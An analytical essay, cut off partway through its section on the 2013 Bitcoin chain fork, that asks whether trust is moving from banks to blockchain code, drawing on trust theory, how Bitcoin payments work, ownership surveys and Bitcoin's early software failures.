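# Whether trust is moving from institutions to code: the evidence from cryptocurrencies

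## What trust in code means and how a blockchain works

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can hold and send to one another without a bank keeping the accounts. Bitcoin, which started running in January 2009, was the first to be widely used, and Ethereum, which followed in 2015, is the best known of its successors. Each records its transactions in a blockchain, a shared record made of linked blocks that many computers maintain by following the same rules. These rules, written as software, are called the protocol. Anyone can run the software, and no company or government operates either network.

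Supporters have held from the start that people can rely on such code instead of bankers and officials. Some writers go further and treat cryptocurrencies as a sign that trust in general is moving from institutions to algorithms. Whether this shift has happened is an empirical question, as is whether people keep relying on code after it has failed. The second question matters more to anyone with savings in the system.

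### The claim that trust is moving

The original Bitcoin proposal was narrower than what others later made of it. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), posted to a cryptography mailing list on 1 November 2008, about seven weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, announced an electronic cash system with "no trusted third party". Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of a person or group whose identity remains unknown. The system was meant to solve a practical problem. Because banks can reverse online payments, sellers have to be wary of customers, ask them for more information than the sale needs, and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Banknotes avoid this problem in person, but nothing like them existed online. Nakamoto proposed replacing trust with cryptographic proof, so that buyer and seller could deal directly and reversing a payment would take an impractical amount of computing.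 People could use the system without changing their view of banks, since it only removed the need for a trusted party to make sure that nobody spends the same coin twice.

Rachel Botsman, who writes on trust and technology, set out the broader thesis in *Trust in 2030*, a 2017 essay for the World Economic Forum. She says that trust in banks, governments and the media has sunk to record lows, but that trust is still plentiful and she expects it to grow as it passes to the many. She argues that it has shifted from experts and regulators to peers and fellow users, and calls the result distributed trust. Her examples run from Airbnb and Uber to Bitcoin and Ethereum, which bypass banks. By 2030, she expected, cryptocurrencies would be mainstream money, and bankers, lawyers and other paid intermediaries would have to prove their worth against an unalterable ledger. She also worried that a generation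 raised with talking devices would trust algorithms too easily. However, an Airbnb guest relies on a host and the company behind the booking, while a bitcoin user has no host to rate. Most of Botsman's examples involve people trusting other people through a platform, and she asserts without argument that this trust extends to a protocol.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, by contrast, sees bitcoin as a step back. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) reported his remarks in May 2024 to the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. He called bitcoin "a currency of distrust", a sort of electronic gold for people who do not want banks and governments to create money as they like. Harari thinks that money exists to build trust between strangers, and that letting banks and governments create more of it has built more trust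 over the last few centuries. He concedes, in a post that TokenRadar reproduces, that there may be good reasons to distrust the issuers of dollars and yen. Blockworks' *Trust matters*, a newsletter of July 2024, records the reply of bitcoin's supporters that if two people both distrust a government, a currency that leaves the government out should let them cooperate more, not less. That is a fair point about those two people, but it does not address Harari's larger worry about what happens to a society that stops trying to make its institutions trustworthy.

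He also warned the central bankers that perhaps one person in a hundred understands the financial system now, and that if artificial intelligence made it too complicated for anyone to understand, power would pass to the machines and voters could hold nobody to account. By August 2026 he was describing the transfer as under way. In an interview with The Economist, which ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) carries in Russian translation, he sketched a likely future in which people stop trusting each other and believe only AI. He said this has begun with cryptocurrencies, because many holders disbelieve bankers, whom they see as part of an elite, and believe the algorithms. This is the clearest recent statement of the claim under test. He also said that cryptocurrency is in essence money that AI created, but that does not fit Bitcoin, whose protocol is a fixed set of rules that people wrote and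 involves no learning or judgement.

The claim that trust is moving from institutions to code combines two attitudes, distrust of institutions and trust in code. Sandberg (2026), in *Bitcoin as a Sign of Our Times*, also finds two sentiments behind bitcoin's appeal, faith in technological progress and distrust of banks and governments, and thinks both are misguided. A person can have either one without the other. A bitcoin enthusiast, for example, may be content with her bank. Botsman and Harari both describe a single movement of trust from bankers and other authorities to something new. Evidence for such a movement would have to show that the same people who lost trust in the old authorities also began to trust something new.

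### Trust and confidence

The word "trust" covers two attitudes, which De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020) distinguish in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Trust in the strict sense means accepting vulnerability to someone who could choose to let you down. A used-car buyer who takes the salesman's word does this, knowing that the car may be a dud and that he could have bought a new one. Confidence means expecting a system to behave predictably without weighing anyone's intentions, as airline passengers who know nothing about engines do because planes so seldom crash. People whose trust is misplaced take part of the blame because they chose to trust, whereas people whose confidence fails saw no choice and blame other people or events. Trust also needs an addressee, such as a person or company one could write a letter to. One cannot write to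 the economy, which has no intentions and so cannot betray anybody.

Enthusiasts call blockchains "trustless". According to De Filippi and colleagues, blockchains supply confidence in place of trust. If the code is open, anyone with the skill can work out what the software will do with a given input, and the more predictable the output, the less it matters who runs the computers. A central bank can decide, within its mandate, to issue more money, whereas Bitcoin's rules release new coins on a public timetable. But the timetable holds only while the people around the network keep to it. Miners might collude, developers might change the rules, and a regulator might make the currency very hard to use. Users therefore need less trust in any one person, but they still have to place a little trust in many people, most of whom they could not name.

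Five years later, de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) restated the argument with tidier definitions in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*. They now define trust as a relationship between persons in which someone consciously chooses to be vulnerable under risk or uncertainty, as when a parent leaves a child with a babysitter. If that trust fails, the truster feels betrayed. Confidence is a strong sense of assurance about a process, such as the working of a cash machine, and is based on regular patterns and institutional arrangements. When it fails, people criticise the system. They deny that trust and confidence are two ends of one scale, since a client can have confidence in the standards of the legal profession and still need to trust a particular lawyer.

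They also fit blockchains into a history of the web in which each stage moved the problem of trust without eliminating it. Strangers on the early web had little reason to trust one another. Platforms such as Facebook and Airbnb partly addressed this by policing their own sites, but users then had to trust the platforms. Blockchains remove the platform's operator, but users still depend on whoever has influence over the network and on the applications they use to reach it, which may be faulty or designed to deceive.

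The cash machine example complicates the claim that trust is moving. By these definitions, most people already have confidence in their bank, rather than trust, most of the time. They expect the card to work without assessing the character of the bank's directors. So a person who moves savings from a bank to bitcoin may be exchanging confidence in one system for confidence in another. The difference would be that the new system is backed by mathematics and economic incentives instead of laws, supervisors and deposit insurance.

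Becker and Bodó (2021), in *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, surveyed the academic dispute and found that one camp thinks blockchains make trust unnecessary, another thinks they shift it, and many works never define the word. They list whether users trust the technology or the humans behind it as an open question, and somebody who tells an interviewer "I trust bitcoin" could mean either.

### One bitcoin payment, from signature to confirmed block

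Suppose Ana owes Ben 0.01 bitcoin. Her wallet, a program on her phone, holds a private key, which is a secret number *k* chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The wallet uses it to compute a public key, *K* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a particular curve and the multiplication follows the rules of elliptic-curve cryptography. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but recovering *k* from *K* would have taken around 2¹²⁸ steps by the best general method published for ordinary computers by the time Bitcoin began, far more than all the computers in the world could perform. The private key authorises spending, and the public key lets others check the authorisation.

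The blockchain holds a list of past payments, each with a condition specifying which key may spend it, rather than an account in Ana's name. Ana's wallet selects an earlier payment to her of 0.015 and writes a message that spends all of it: 0.01 goes to Ben's address (a short code that his wallet derived from his public key), 0.0049 comes back to Ana as change, and the remaining 0.0001 is a fee. The wallet then combines the message with Ana's private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, without learning the private key.

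The wallet sends the signed message to a few computers on the network. Each computer checks that the signature is valid, that the earlier payment exists and is unspent, and that the amounts going out do not exceed the amount coming in. If the message passes, the computer forwards it to others, and within seconds most of the network has it.

Ben could still lose the payment, because Ana could sign a second message sending the same 0.015 to a friend, and that signature would be just as valid. Signatures show who authorised a payment but not which of two payments came first. Banks prevent this double-spending by keeping the only official list. Bitcoin has no official keeper, so its network needs another way to agree on the order of payments.

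A miner is the operator of a computer that adds blocks to the record in return for new coins and fees. The miner gathers waiting payments into a candidate block and gives it a short header, which contains a digest of those payments, a digest of the previous block's header, and a number the miner can change freely. A hash function turns the header into what looks like a random number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶. If the result is below a target *T*, the block is valid. Each try succeeds with probability *T*/2²⁵⁶, and the design assumes that nobody can do better than guessing. The miner therefore keeps changing the free number and trying again, trillions of times a second on modern equipment. The protocol resets *T* every 2,016 blocks so that the whole network averages about one block every ten minutes. A miner who finds a valid block publishes it, and the other computers check it almost instantly and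 start on the next.

The winner also collects the reward, which De Filippi and colleagues gave as 12.5 bitcoins in 2020. The protocol halves the reward every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, and it has been 3.125 bitcoins since April 2024.

Once a block includes Ana's payment, Ben has one confirmation, and every later block adds another. Each header contains a digest of the one before, so altering an old payment would invalidate every later block. To take her money back, Ana would have to redo the work for the block containing her payment and every block after it, and overtake the honest miners, because the computers on the network accept the valid chain with the most work. If she controls a share *q* of the total computing power, where *q* is less than half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance that she ever catches up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))*ᶻ*. With a tenth of the power and six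 blocks to make up, the chance is about one in 530,000. With half or more of the power, she is certain to catch up eventually.

### What the user relies on

Ben can accept the money without knowing Ana, but he still relies on much else, starting with the mathematics. De Filippi and colleagues write that mathematics needs no trust insofar as people can prove that it works. Here that holds for only part of the mathematics. People can prove that a correctly made signature will pass the check, but they have to assume that nobody can work out the private key from the public key. When Bitcoin began, that assumption rested on a little over two decades in which nobody had published an efficient way to do it on an ordinary computer. The hash function rests on a similar assumption. Users can have good reason to be confident in these assumptions, but their confidence depends on a track record of failed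 attacks and on the experts who report on it.

In 2025 de Filippi and colleagues wrote that users can be confident that code on a blockchain will "always execute precisely as planned". "As written" would be more exact, because the program that implements a protocol can contain mistakes, which thousands of computers will then all carry out. Bitcoin's supporters have the motto "Don't Trust, Verify", and the code is open to all, but few people can read it, and fewer do. The 2020 paper acknowledges in a note drawing on Luhmann that even a fully transparent system may be too complex for an individual to analyse, in which case it makes more sense to trust the people who built it.

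The design assumes that miners will follow their incentives. Honest mining pays, and an attack would damage the currency in which the attacker gets paid. This argument works best when there are many independent miners, but miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. According to De Filippi and colleagues, the three largest pools together had nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power in September 2019. Pool operators can talk to one another and could choose to collude, so a user who counts on them not to is trusting them by the definition above, whether or not the user thinks about it.

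It is harder to say whether relying on developers takes confidence or trust. Anyone may propose a change to Bitcoin's software, but only a few people can accept one into the main version, and the operators of the network's computers then decide whether to install it. Some of these technical choices have political effects because they change what the currency is and what it may be worth. De Filippi and colleagues borrow the example of a client who is confident in a plumber's skill with pipes but would still need a good deal of trust to leave her child with him.

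English courts have considered whether bitcoin owners legally entrust their property to the software's developers. Craig Wright, who said he had invented Bitcoin (a court rejected that claim in 2024), alleged that thieves had taken coins worth £3 billion from his company, Tulip Trading, and that Bitcoin's core developers had a duty to write a patch that would give him back control of them. The High Court held that owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to a shifting and unidentified group of developers. The Court of Appeal thought that such a duty was arguable because nobody else is in a position to correct the software.

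All of this assumes that Ana holds her own key, but many owners do not. They buy coins through an exchange and leave them there, which makes the exchange their custodian, meaning that it holds the private keys for them. When one customer of an exchange pays another, the company can change two numbers in its own database, and the blockchain need not record anything. The customer has a claim on the company, much like a bank depositor's but often with weaker protection, and relies on the company to use the blockchain on their behalf. The Quantum Space's *Who Can You Trust in a Trustless Economy?* (2026) distinguishes between what a blockchain can verify and the issuers, exchanges and other intermediaries on whom users still depend.

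### What would count as evidence

Trust has moved from banks to protocols only if the same people have come to trust banks less and protocols more. If trust in banks falls across a country while bitcoin ownership rises, the people who lost trust and the people who bought may be different people. If bitcoin owners distrust banks more than their neighbours do, they may always have done so and bought bitcoin because it suited them, in which case their trust has not moved. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence still. An essay in the British magazine Prospect suggests that trust explains why talk of blockchains is unavoidable in the United States and easier to avoid in Europe. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that any individual American has changed her mind. The best evidence would come from asking the same people at intervals how much they trust their bank, the protocol and,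 separately, the company through which they use it.

Confidence in code counts as stable here if people keep relying on the code after a failure and no institution has rescued them. Users must have noticed the failure and been free to leave, because holding coins they cannot withdraw doesn't show confidence. A bailout, a court order or a regulator's guarantee would mean that users still depended on the old institutions. Repairs by developers resemble an institutional rescue to varying degrees. Correcting a fault so that the software does what everyone thought it did is ordinary maintenance, but when a handful of people agree to set aside a result that the rules produced, they are doing what officials do.

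The theory gives no clear prediction about stability. De Filippi and colleagues report that a single breach can end trust, while confidence is sturdier because it rests on a broader pattern of experience. They cite Watergate, which ruined Americans' trust in President Nixon but, on this reading, did not end their confidence in democracy. They also observe that when confidence does fail, people may begin to question the essential nature of what they relied on. Watergate is an awkward precedent for code because courts and Congress visibly corrected that failure, and Bitcoin's supporters need confidence that can survive without such institutions.

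Price is an unreliable measure of trust, though Harari treated it as one in an interview with the IMF's magazine in December 2024, when he said that one can see people's trust in the story of bitcoin rise and fall with its value. People buy for many reasons, often because they expect somebody else to pay more later, and a speculator can expect that even while thinking the whole scheme worthless. Because the protocol fixes the supply of new coins, any change in demand directly affects the price, including changes caused by interest rates or fashion. The price can halve in a month when the software has worked without a fault, and it can recover after a failure because a government stepped in.

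Owning cryptocurrency is also weak evidence of trust in its protocol. An owner may still value having a bank account, and one who bought through an exchange now relies on another company. Blockchain data counts addresses rather than people, and some of the coins that have not moved for years belong to owners who lost their keys. Withdrawing coins from a custodian and accepting the risk of guarding the key oneself is better evidence of confidence in the protocol, though the owner may only have stopped trusting the custodian.

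## Surveys of why people hold cryptocurrency

If people buy cryptocurrency because they have lost trust in banks, owners should distrust banks more than non-owners do. Greater distrust among owners would not prove that anyone's trust had moved, but its absence would be strong evidence against this explanation, at least for ordinary buyers. Economists have compared the two groups in the United States and Austria, but both samples included only a few dozen owners.

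### How American owners rate cash and banks

*Distrust or speculation?* (Auer and Tercero-Lucas, 2021) uses the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Consumer Payment Choice, a representative survey of how Americans pay for things. The paper uses data from 2014 to 2019, and its main analysis is based on the 2019 wave, which had 3,235 usable respondents. Nearly three-quarters of them knew of at least one cryptocurrency, but only 1.4%, or about 45 people, owned any.

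Respondents rated the security of three ways of paying, from 1 (very risky) to 5 (very secure). Cash averaged 2.7, payments made with a bank account number 2.8, and bills paid through online banking 3.3. They rated convenience on a similar scale. Auer and Tercero-Lucas then estimated a regression of this form:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃*X* + ε

Here *Y* is 1 if a person owns cryptocurrency and 0 otherwise, *D* records whether the person uses a debit card, a payment app or PayPal, *S* holds the ratings of security and convenience, and *X* covers age, sex, race, marriage, and either education or income. The last term, ε, is the variation these variables don't explain. The security coefficient in β₂ is the change in the chance of owning cryptocurrency when a person rates a payment method one step more secure and the other variables stay the same. It should be negative if owners distrust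 cash or banks.

Cryptocurrency ownership was almost unrelated to how secure people considered cash, online banking or account-number payments. Without controls for other variables, each step up the security scale was associated with a drop in ownership of 0.1 percentage points for cash and for online banking, and 0.2 points for account-number payments. With controls, the estimates lay between −0.2 and +0.1 points. None differed from zero by more than chance could explain, and the result held among people who had heard of cryptocurrency. Men were about two percentage points more likely than women to own some, and people who had used a payment app were about two and a half points more likely to own some than those who had not. Owners did find account-number payments less convenient, but that is a complaint about service rather than security.

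Auer and Tercero-Lucas wrote in their working paper that they "disprove the hypothesis" that distrust of official currencies or regulated finance motivates investors, but in the journal version, *Distrust or speculation?* (2022), they wrote that they found "no evidence" for it. The later wording is right, because 45 owners are too few to disprove the hypothesis. The standard error on the account-number rating is 0.4 points, so the data are compatible with ownership rising by one percentage point for each step down the security scale. That would be a large effect when only 1.4% of people own any cryptocurrency.

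The ratings also may not measure trust in bankers. Somebody who thinks that bankers escaped punishment for the 2008 crisis may still regard online banking as very secure, and a contented customer may call it risky because of hackers. By the definitions of De Filippi and colleagues, a security rating is closer to confidence in a payment system than to trust in the people who run it. The survey therefore offers little evidence on Harari's claim, which was about people who do not believe bankers because they see them as members of an elite.

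One result does suggest that worry may play a role. For each step lower that people rated the security of cash, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to have heard of a cryptocurrency, or a little over two points when the regression included the other variables. Doubts about the security of banks showed no such pattern. Auer and Tercero-Lucas suggest that people who are uneasy about cash look into the alternatives and then decide not to buy. That is possible, but people might also get both the unease and the knowledge from reading a lot of technology news.

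### Austrian owners and would-be buyers

Stix (2019), in *Ownership and purchase intention of crypto-assets*, used a survey with better questions about trust. His employer, the Austrian central bank, commissioned two rounds of face-to-face interviews in spring and autumn 2018, each with about 1,400 residents aged 14 or over. The interviewers asked directly about trust in banks, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the government, and how sure people were that Austria would still have a stable currency in five years. Only 38 respondents owned cryptocurrency.

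Stix found that distrust and ownership did go together. Among internet users who had heard of cryptocurrency, people who distrusted banks had 2.9 times the odds of owning some (an odds ratio of 2.9), after adjusting for age, sex, education, wealth, attitude to risk and interest in technology. The odds are the chance of owning divided by the chance of not owning. People who doubted the euro's stability over five years had 3.2 times the odds. Both ratios were statistically significant. Willingness to take financial risks was more strongly associated with ownership, with an odds ratio of about seven.

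The details fit poorly with a general move away from institutions. Neither distrust of the ECB nor expecting higher inflation over the next year predicted ownership. In the raw figures, owners trusted the ECB more than people who had heard of cryptocurrency but did not own any. Stix also included distrust of public television, to account for people who are generally distrustful, and found that those who distrusted it were less likely to own cryptocurrency. In the spring interviews he could separate two kinds of distrust in banks. Doubts about the safety of savings had no significant link with ownership, while distrust of the bank's financial advice had a weak one. A customer who thinks his bank's adviser is selling him poor funds may decide to pick his own investments, possibly including bitcoin, even if he does not believe the bank will lose his money.

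A deeper problem with the association among owners is reverse causation, since buying cryptocurrency may lead people to distrust banks. Suppose a man buys bitcoin in 2017 because a friend has made money on it. He starts reading forums where people complain about banks, and in 2018 he tells an interviewer that he distrusts them. In the data he looks the same as a man who bought bitcoin because he had already lost trust in banks. Stix adds that owners may adopt opinions that justify a purchase they have already made. A third factor, such as an expectation of profit, could also explain the link.

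He therefore compared people who had never owned cryptocurrency but said they were very likely to buy bitcoin some day with other non-owners, whose attitude to banks also could not be a consequence of owning it. The association disappeared in this group, with odds ratios of 0.88 for distrust of banks and 1.01 for doubts about the euro, where 1 means no difference. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 for distrust of banks, which allows a modest effect but excludes one as strong as the ratio of 2.9 among owners. The same people were far more likely to plan a purchase if they expected a profit (odds ratio 6.2) or thought cryptocurrency better for payments (7.3).

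The comparison of would-be buyers is less exposed to reverse causation than the comparison of owners, although people can read the forums before buying anything. Saying that one will probably buy some day doesn't commit anyone to buying, and the question set no date. Interviewers asked it only of people who had heard of cryptocurrency and had not already said they had absolutely no interest, so it covers about a third of the sample. The hardest problem is that the most distrustful people may already have bought, in which case they would count as owners and this comparison would miss them. Distrust could therefore have mattered to the first few thousand Austrian buyers even if it didn't matter at all to the next wave.

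Stix tentatively concludes that trust plays a limited role, and the owners' explanations support him. They could choose several reasons from a list of five, and 72% chose the prospect of capital gains, 51% an interest in technology, and 9% (three or four of the 38 owners) a lack of trust in the euro or in banks.

### Comparing places and shocks

Saiedi, Broström and Ruiz reached the opposite conclusion in a study of Bitcoin's infrastructure. They counted the world's publicly visible Bitcoin nodes, the computers that run the software and check transactions, between 2014 and 2018. According to a summary by Auer and Tercero-Lucas, they argue that low trust in the financial system helped the infrastructure spread, and they also found more support for Bitcoin in cities with well-developed banking. The two findings are compatible, since people can resent banks even where banking is well developed.

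Running a node is a better sign of confidence in the protocol than owning coins, because node operators check for themselves that transactions follow the rules and earn nothing for it. The node study and the household surveys could all be right if distrust drives a small group of committed users while most buyers want a profit. But the study compares places rather than people, and a node's internet address may belong to a rented machine in a data centre far from its operator.

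A sudden shock is a better test than differences between places because researchers can see what people do after an institution lets them down. Auer and Tercero-Lucas describe a small example from early 2021, when the trading app Robinhood suspended purchases of shares in the retailer GameStop. Many customers wrongly concluded that the app was protecting hedge funds, and a lot of money then flowed into cryptocurrencies. The timing fits the idea that distrust drove people to buy, but prices were already rising, Elon Musk was promoting the cryptocurrency dogecoin to his followers, and nobody knows how many of the buyers were angry Robinhood customers.

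In *Who owns crypto in the euro area?*, Zamora-Pérez analysed a 2022 ECB survey of 39,507 adults in 17 countries. The sample included 1,753 cryptocurrency owners, whereas earlier surveys had very few. Owners were more likely than other people to keep a reserve of cash, and they valued its privacy. So they had not rejected central bank money. The reserve is hard to interpret, since it could reflect distrust of banks or simple prudence.

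Zamora-Pérez tested whether holding cash affects cryptocurrency ownership by using pandemic disruptions, such as a fear of handling notes or difficulty reaching a cash machine, as instrumental variables. This method assumes that the disruptions changed how much cash people kept but had nothing to do with their opinion of cryptocurrency, so any resulting change in ownership must come from the change in cash. Among people whose cash holdings changed because of these disruptions, building a cash reserve made them about ten percentage points less likely to own cryptocurrency. Zamora-Pérez takes this to mean that households under stress prefer the central bank's money.

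An effect of ten percentage points is very large when only about 4% of the sample owned any cryptocurrency. Either ownership was already far higher among the people affected, or the estimate is too big. The method also fails if the disruptions affected ownership in another way. For example, someone afraid of touching banknotes might try various digital payments, including cryptocurrency. And the pandemic did not discredit banks or central banks, so we cannot infer from a household's preference for cash in 2020 what it would do after a bank failure.

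A banking crisis, a steep devaluation or a government freeze on withdrawals would be a more direct test of whether trust is moving from institutions to code, but even then a rise in cryptocurrency ownership would be ambiguous. Suppose a saver in a country with high inflation buys a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. She has good reason to distrust her own central bank, but she now relies on the US central bank and usually on a company that promises to redeem the token. Her trust has moved from one set of institutions to another, although she also relies on the token's code.

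### Ownership since 2021

The Austrian and American surveys took place when few people owned cryptocurrency. Many more have bought some since, and they have seen large failures such as the collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD in May 2022 and of the exchange FTX that November. If confidence in code is fragile, people should have given up cryptocurrency after these failures.

Three survey series cover the period. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether they have ever invested in, traded or used a cryptocurrency. The Federal Reserve asks about use during the past year in its annual household survey, and the latest results are in *Banking* (2026). The newest figures for the euro area come from the ECB's 2024 survey, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Cryptocurrencies growing more popular in eurozone, says ECB* (2024).

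| Survey year | US adults who have ever used cryptocurrency | US adults who used it in the past year | Euro-area consumers who own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 12% | – |
| 2022 | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| 2023 | 17% | 7% | – |
| 2024 | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| 2025 | – | 10% | – |
| 2026 | 19% | – | – |

The two American columns measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree. Pew counts everyone who has ever used cryptocurrency, so its figure can hardly fall when people give it up. The Federal Reserve's figure can fall, and it dropped by two-fifths between 2021 and 2023 before recovering most of the loss by 2025. Prices followed a similar path, so it is impossible to say how much of the decline came from a loss of confidence and how much from disappointment with a bad investment. In Pew's survey of July 2022, after TerraUSD collapsed but before FTX did, nearly half of users said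 their investments had done worse than they expected (Faverio and Massarat, 2022, *46% of Americans who have invested in cryptocurrency say it’s done worse*).

Cryptocurrency ownership in the euro area more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Because the comparison starts in 2022, it is a poor guide to opinion before that year's collapses, but it shows little sign of a lasting retreat from cryptocurrency.

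Cryptocurrency buyers have mostly kept their bank accounts. The Federal Reserve found that 6% of American adults had no bank account in 2025, unchanged since 2021. In the euro area, the ECB reports that the share of consumers with a payment account rose from 91% in 2022 to 93% in 2024, while cryptocurrency ownership doubled. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most people need a bank account to buy cryptocurrency. Still, a large shift from banks to cryptocurrency should be visible in these figures.

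Recent growth in American cryptocurrency use has come from groups with little obvious reason to abandon institutions. *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto* (Faverio, 2026) reports that the share of upper-income adults who had ever used it rose from 17% in 2021 to 27% in January 2026, while the share of lower-income adults barely changed, from 15% to 16%. Use rose from 16% to 22% among Republicans and stayed at 17% among Democrats, the first partisan gap Pew has recorded. Most of the Republican increase came after February 2024, a period when Donald Trump returned to the presidency and his administration set out to make the United States the "crypto capital of the world". If Republicans bought cryptocurrency because a president they support recommended it, they were following an authority, though some may well also distrust banks.

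### Reasons that buyers give

Investment is the main reason people give for holding cryptocurrency, regardless of who runs the survey. In Pew's 2022 survey, 78% of users said that wanting a different way to invest was at least a minor reason, and 75% said that cryptocurrency was a good way to make money. More than half found it easier to get into than other investments, 39% had more confidence in it than in other investments, and a third wanted to be part of a community. The 39% is the highest figure for anything like trust in these surveys. But it includes people for whom confidence was a minor reason, and respondents were comparing cryptocurrency with investments such as shares and funds, so they could agree while still thinking highly of their banks.

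The Federal Reserve asks people why they used cryptocurrency to buy something or send money in the past year, which 2% of adults did. In 2025, the most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it (26%), followed by speed (19%), privacy (17%) and cost (14%). Only 7% said it was that they don't trust banks, or roughly one American adult in 700. More users than that must distrust banks, because each person could give only one main reason and some who chose privacy may have wanted it from their bank. The Federal Reserve also found that 6% of people without a bank account used cryptocurrency for such transactions, compared with 2% of those with one. Some of the people without accounts may distrust banks, and others may be unable to get an account.

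People do not always know why they buy things, and "to make money" may be easier to say than "because I think the system is rigged". Some people may also have both motives, since anyone who expects governments to debase their currencies will expect bitcoin to rise. Even so, distrust of banks ranked near the bottom in all of these surveys that offered it as a reason, although they came from two countries, used different wording and were up to seven years apart.

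### Confidence after the 2022 collapses

Surveys of confidence in cryptocurrency started too late to show whether the collapses destroyed people's confidence or whether most people never had any. Pew's earliest comparable figure dates from March 2023, four months after FTX failed. At that time, three-quarters of the Americans who had heard of cryptocurrency were not very or not at all confident in its safety and reliability, according to Blockworks' *Majority of US Adults View Crypto as Unsafe, Survey Says*.

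Confidence in cryptocurrency had hardly changed by February 2024. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans aren’t confident in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency* (2024) found that 63% of adults had little or no confidence in it, while only 5% were extremely or very confident. The 63% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 75% because it covers all adults, including the 14% who had heard nothing about cryptocurrency. Among those who had heard of it, the share with little or no confidence works out at about 73%. Pew's results from January 2026, published that June, include no new figure on confidence, so they don't show whether it has changed as use has risen since 2024.

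Among people who had themselves invested in cryptocurrency, 39% were not very or not at all confident that the current ways of using it were safe and reliable, and only 19% were extremely or very confident. Some of them no longer held any by then. Among people who had ever used cryptocurrency, the share who still held any fell from 69% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, with most of the change among richer households. Those who still held it included people who were confident in it and people waiting for a better price.

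Pew asked about "current ways to invest in, trade or use cryptocurrencies". In 2023 and 2024, respondents would have thought of exchanges at least as much as blockchains. The question gave someone who had lost money at FTX but still fully trusted Bitcoin's rules no way to express both views.

### What a panel would need to ask

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether people's trust in banks fell before or after they bought cryptocurrency. None of the surveys above tracked the same people's trust in banks and in protocols over time, and no other published survey seems to have done so.

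The survey that Auer and Tercero-Lucas used interviewed many of its respondents more than once, and 2,652 of them took part in both 2018 and 2019. Those who owned cryptocurrency in 2018 were 55 percentage points more likely to own it in 2019, and the two previous years gave similar figures. The same people also rated the security of cash and banks each time, but there would be too few new buyers among them to show whether people whose ratings fell were more likely to buy cryptocurrency afterwards. With ownership at 1.4%, a group of 2,652 would include fewer than 40 owners, many of whom had bought earlier.

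That is less of an obstacle now, because if a tenth of such a group owned cryptocurrency, there would be about 265 owners to follow. Pew also surveys a standing panel, so some people have probably answered its cryptocurrency questions more than once, but it publishes each survey's results as a separate snapshot.

Interviewing more people would not help without better questions. A useful survey would ask separately about the bank, the protocol and the exchange, and ask who people think would put things right if something went wrong with each. Someone who answered "the government" for all three would be a poor example of trust moving to code.

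## Bitcoin: emergency repairs and the cost of an attack

If people can rely on code without institutions anywhere, they should be able to with Bitcoin. The response to its software failures is better evidence on this than surveys are. Bitcoin has had at least three faults serious enough to threaten the currency, in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Developers did much of the repair work on public forums, chat channels and mailing lists, where anyone can still see who decided what.

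### 184 billion extra coins in 2010

On 15 August 2010, a miner added a block containing a payment that created about 184 billion bitcoins, nearly 8,800 times the protocol's intended limit of 21 million. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) traces this to the software's failure to check whether the total of a payment was too large for the computer to store, although it did check that no single amount was negative. The largest amount it could store was about 92.2 billion bitcoins. The payment sent slightly less than that to each of two addresses, and when the software added the two amounts, the total passed the limit and wrapped round to about −0.01. The payer had put in half a bitcoin, which was more than this incorrect total, so the software accepted the payment.

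Jeff Garzik, a developer, noticed the strange block within about an hour and asked about it on the Bitcoin forum. In another thread, *overflow bug SERIOUS*, a user called lfm described the fault and asked for a quick repair. Nakamoto, who was still running the project, posted a draft less than three hours after Garzik's message, according to LearnBitcoin, and that night released a new version of the software that rejected any payment whose total overflowed. Nakamoto told users to shut down, replace their copy of the blockchain with one that another user had saved, and upgrade. Software that discarded the bad blocks automatically came a day later, because Nakamoto "couldn't write that code fast and carefully enough" on the first evening.

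For some hours there were two records, one with the 184 billion coins and one without. The repair only tightened the rules, so computers running the old software would also accept the new chain once it contained more work than the bad one. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* reports that the new chain overtook the bad one at block 74,691, 53 blocks after the bad block. Accounts of how long this took range from about 15 to 19 hours. Miners who had extended the bad chain lost their rewards of 50 bitcoins a block, but a bitcoin then sold for less than ten US cents, so together they lost a few hundred dollars at most.

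The repair was partly ordinary maintenance, since everyone thought the software already enforced the limit of 21 million. But Nakamoto also persuaded people to discard a payment that the software had accepted, along with about fifty blocks of the record. The decision was easy because nobody had an honest claim to the extra coins. Still, the supply limit survived because a person acted quickly after the code had failed to enforce it.

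### Two versions of the record in 2013

The next failure came from a rule that nobody knew existed. Version 0.8 of the software, released in early 2013, replaced the database used by earlier versions, which could place at most 10,000 locks at once. A lock stops two operations from changing the same entry. On 11 March a miner produced a block that affected more than 5,000 transactions and, as Bitcoin Magazine explained at the time, needed more than 10,000 locks. Computers running version 0.8 accepted the block, many running older versions rejected it, and each group began to extend its own chain.

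Gavin Andresen (2013), then the lead developer, wrote in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that the lock setting had in effect become one of the network's rules. The rule was inconsistent because the number of locks a block needed depended on how each computer had arranged its files. Andresen and his colleagues had tested the largest blocks the protocol allowed without trouble, but it had not occurred to them that a smaller block might need more locks.

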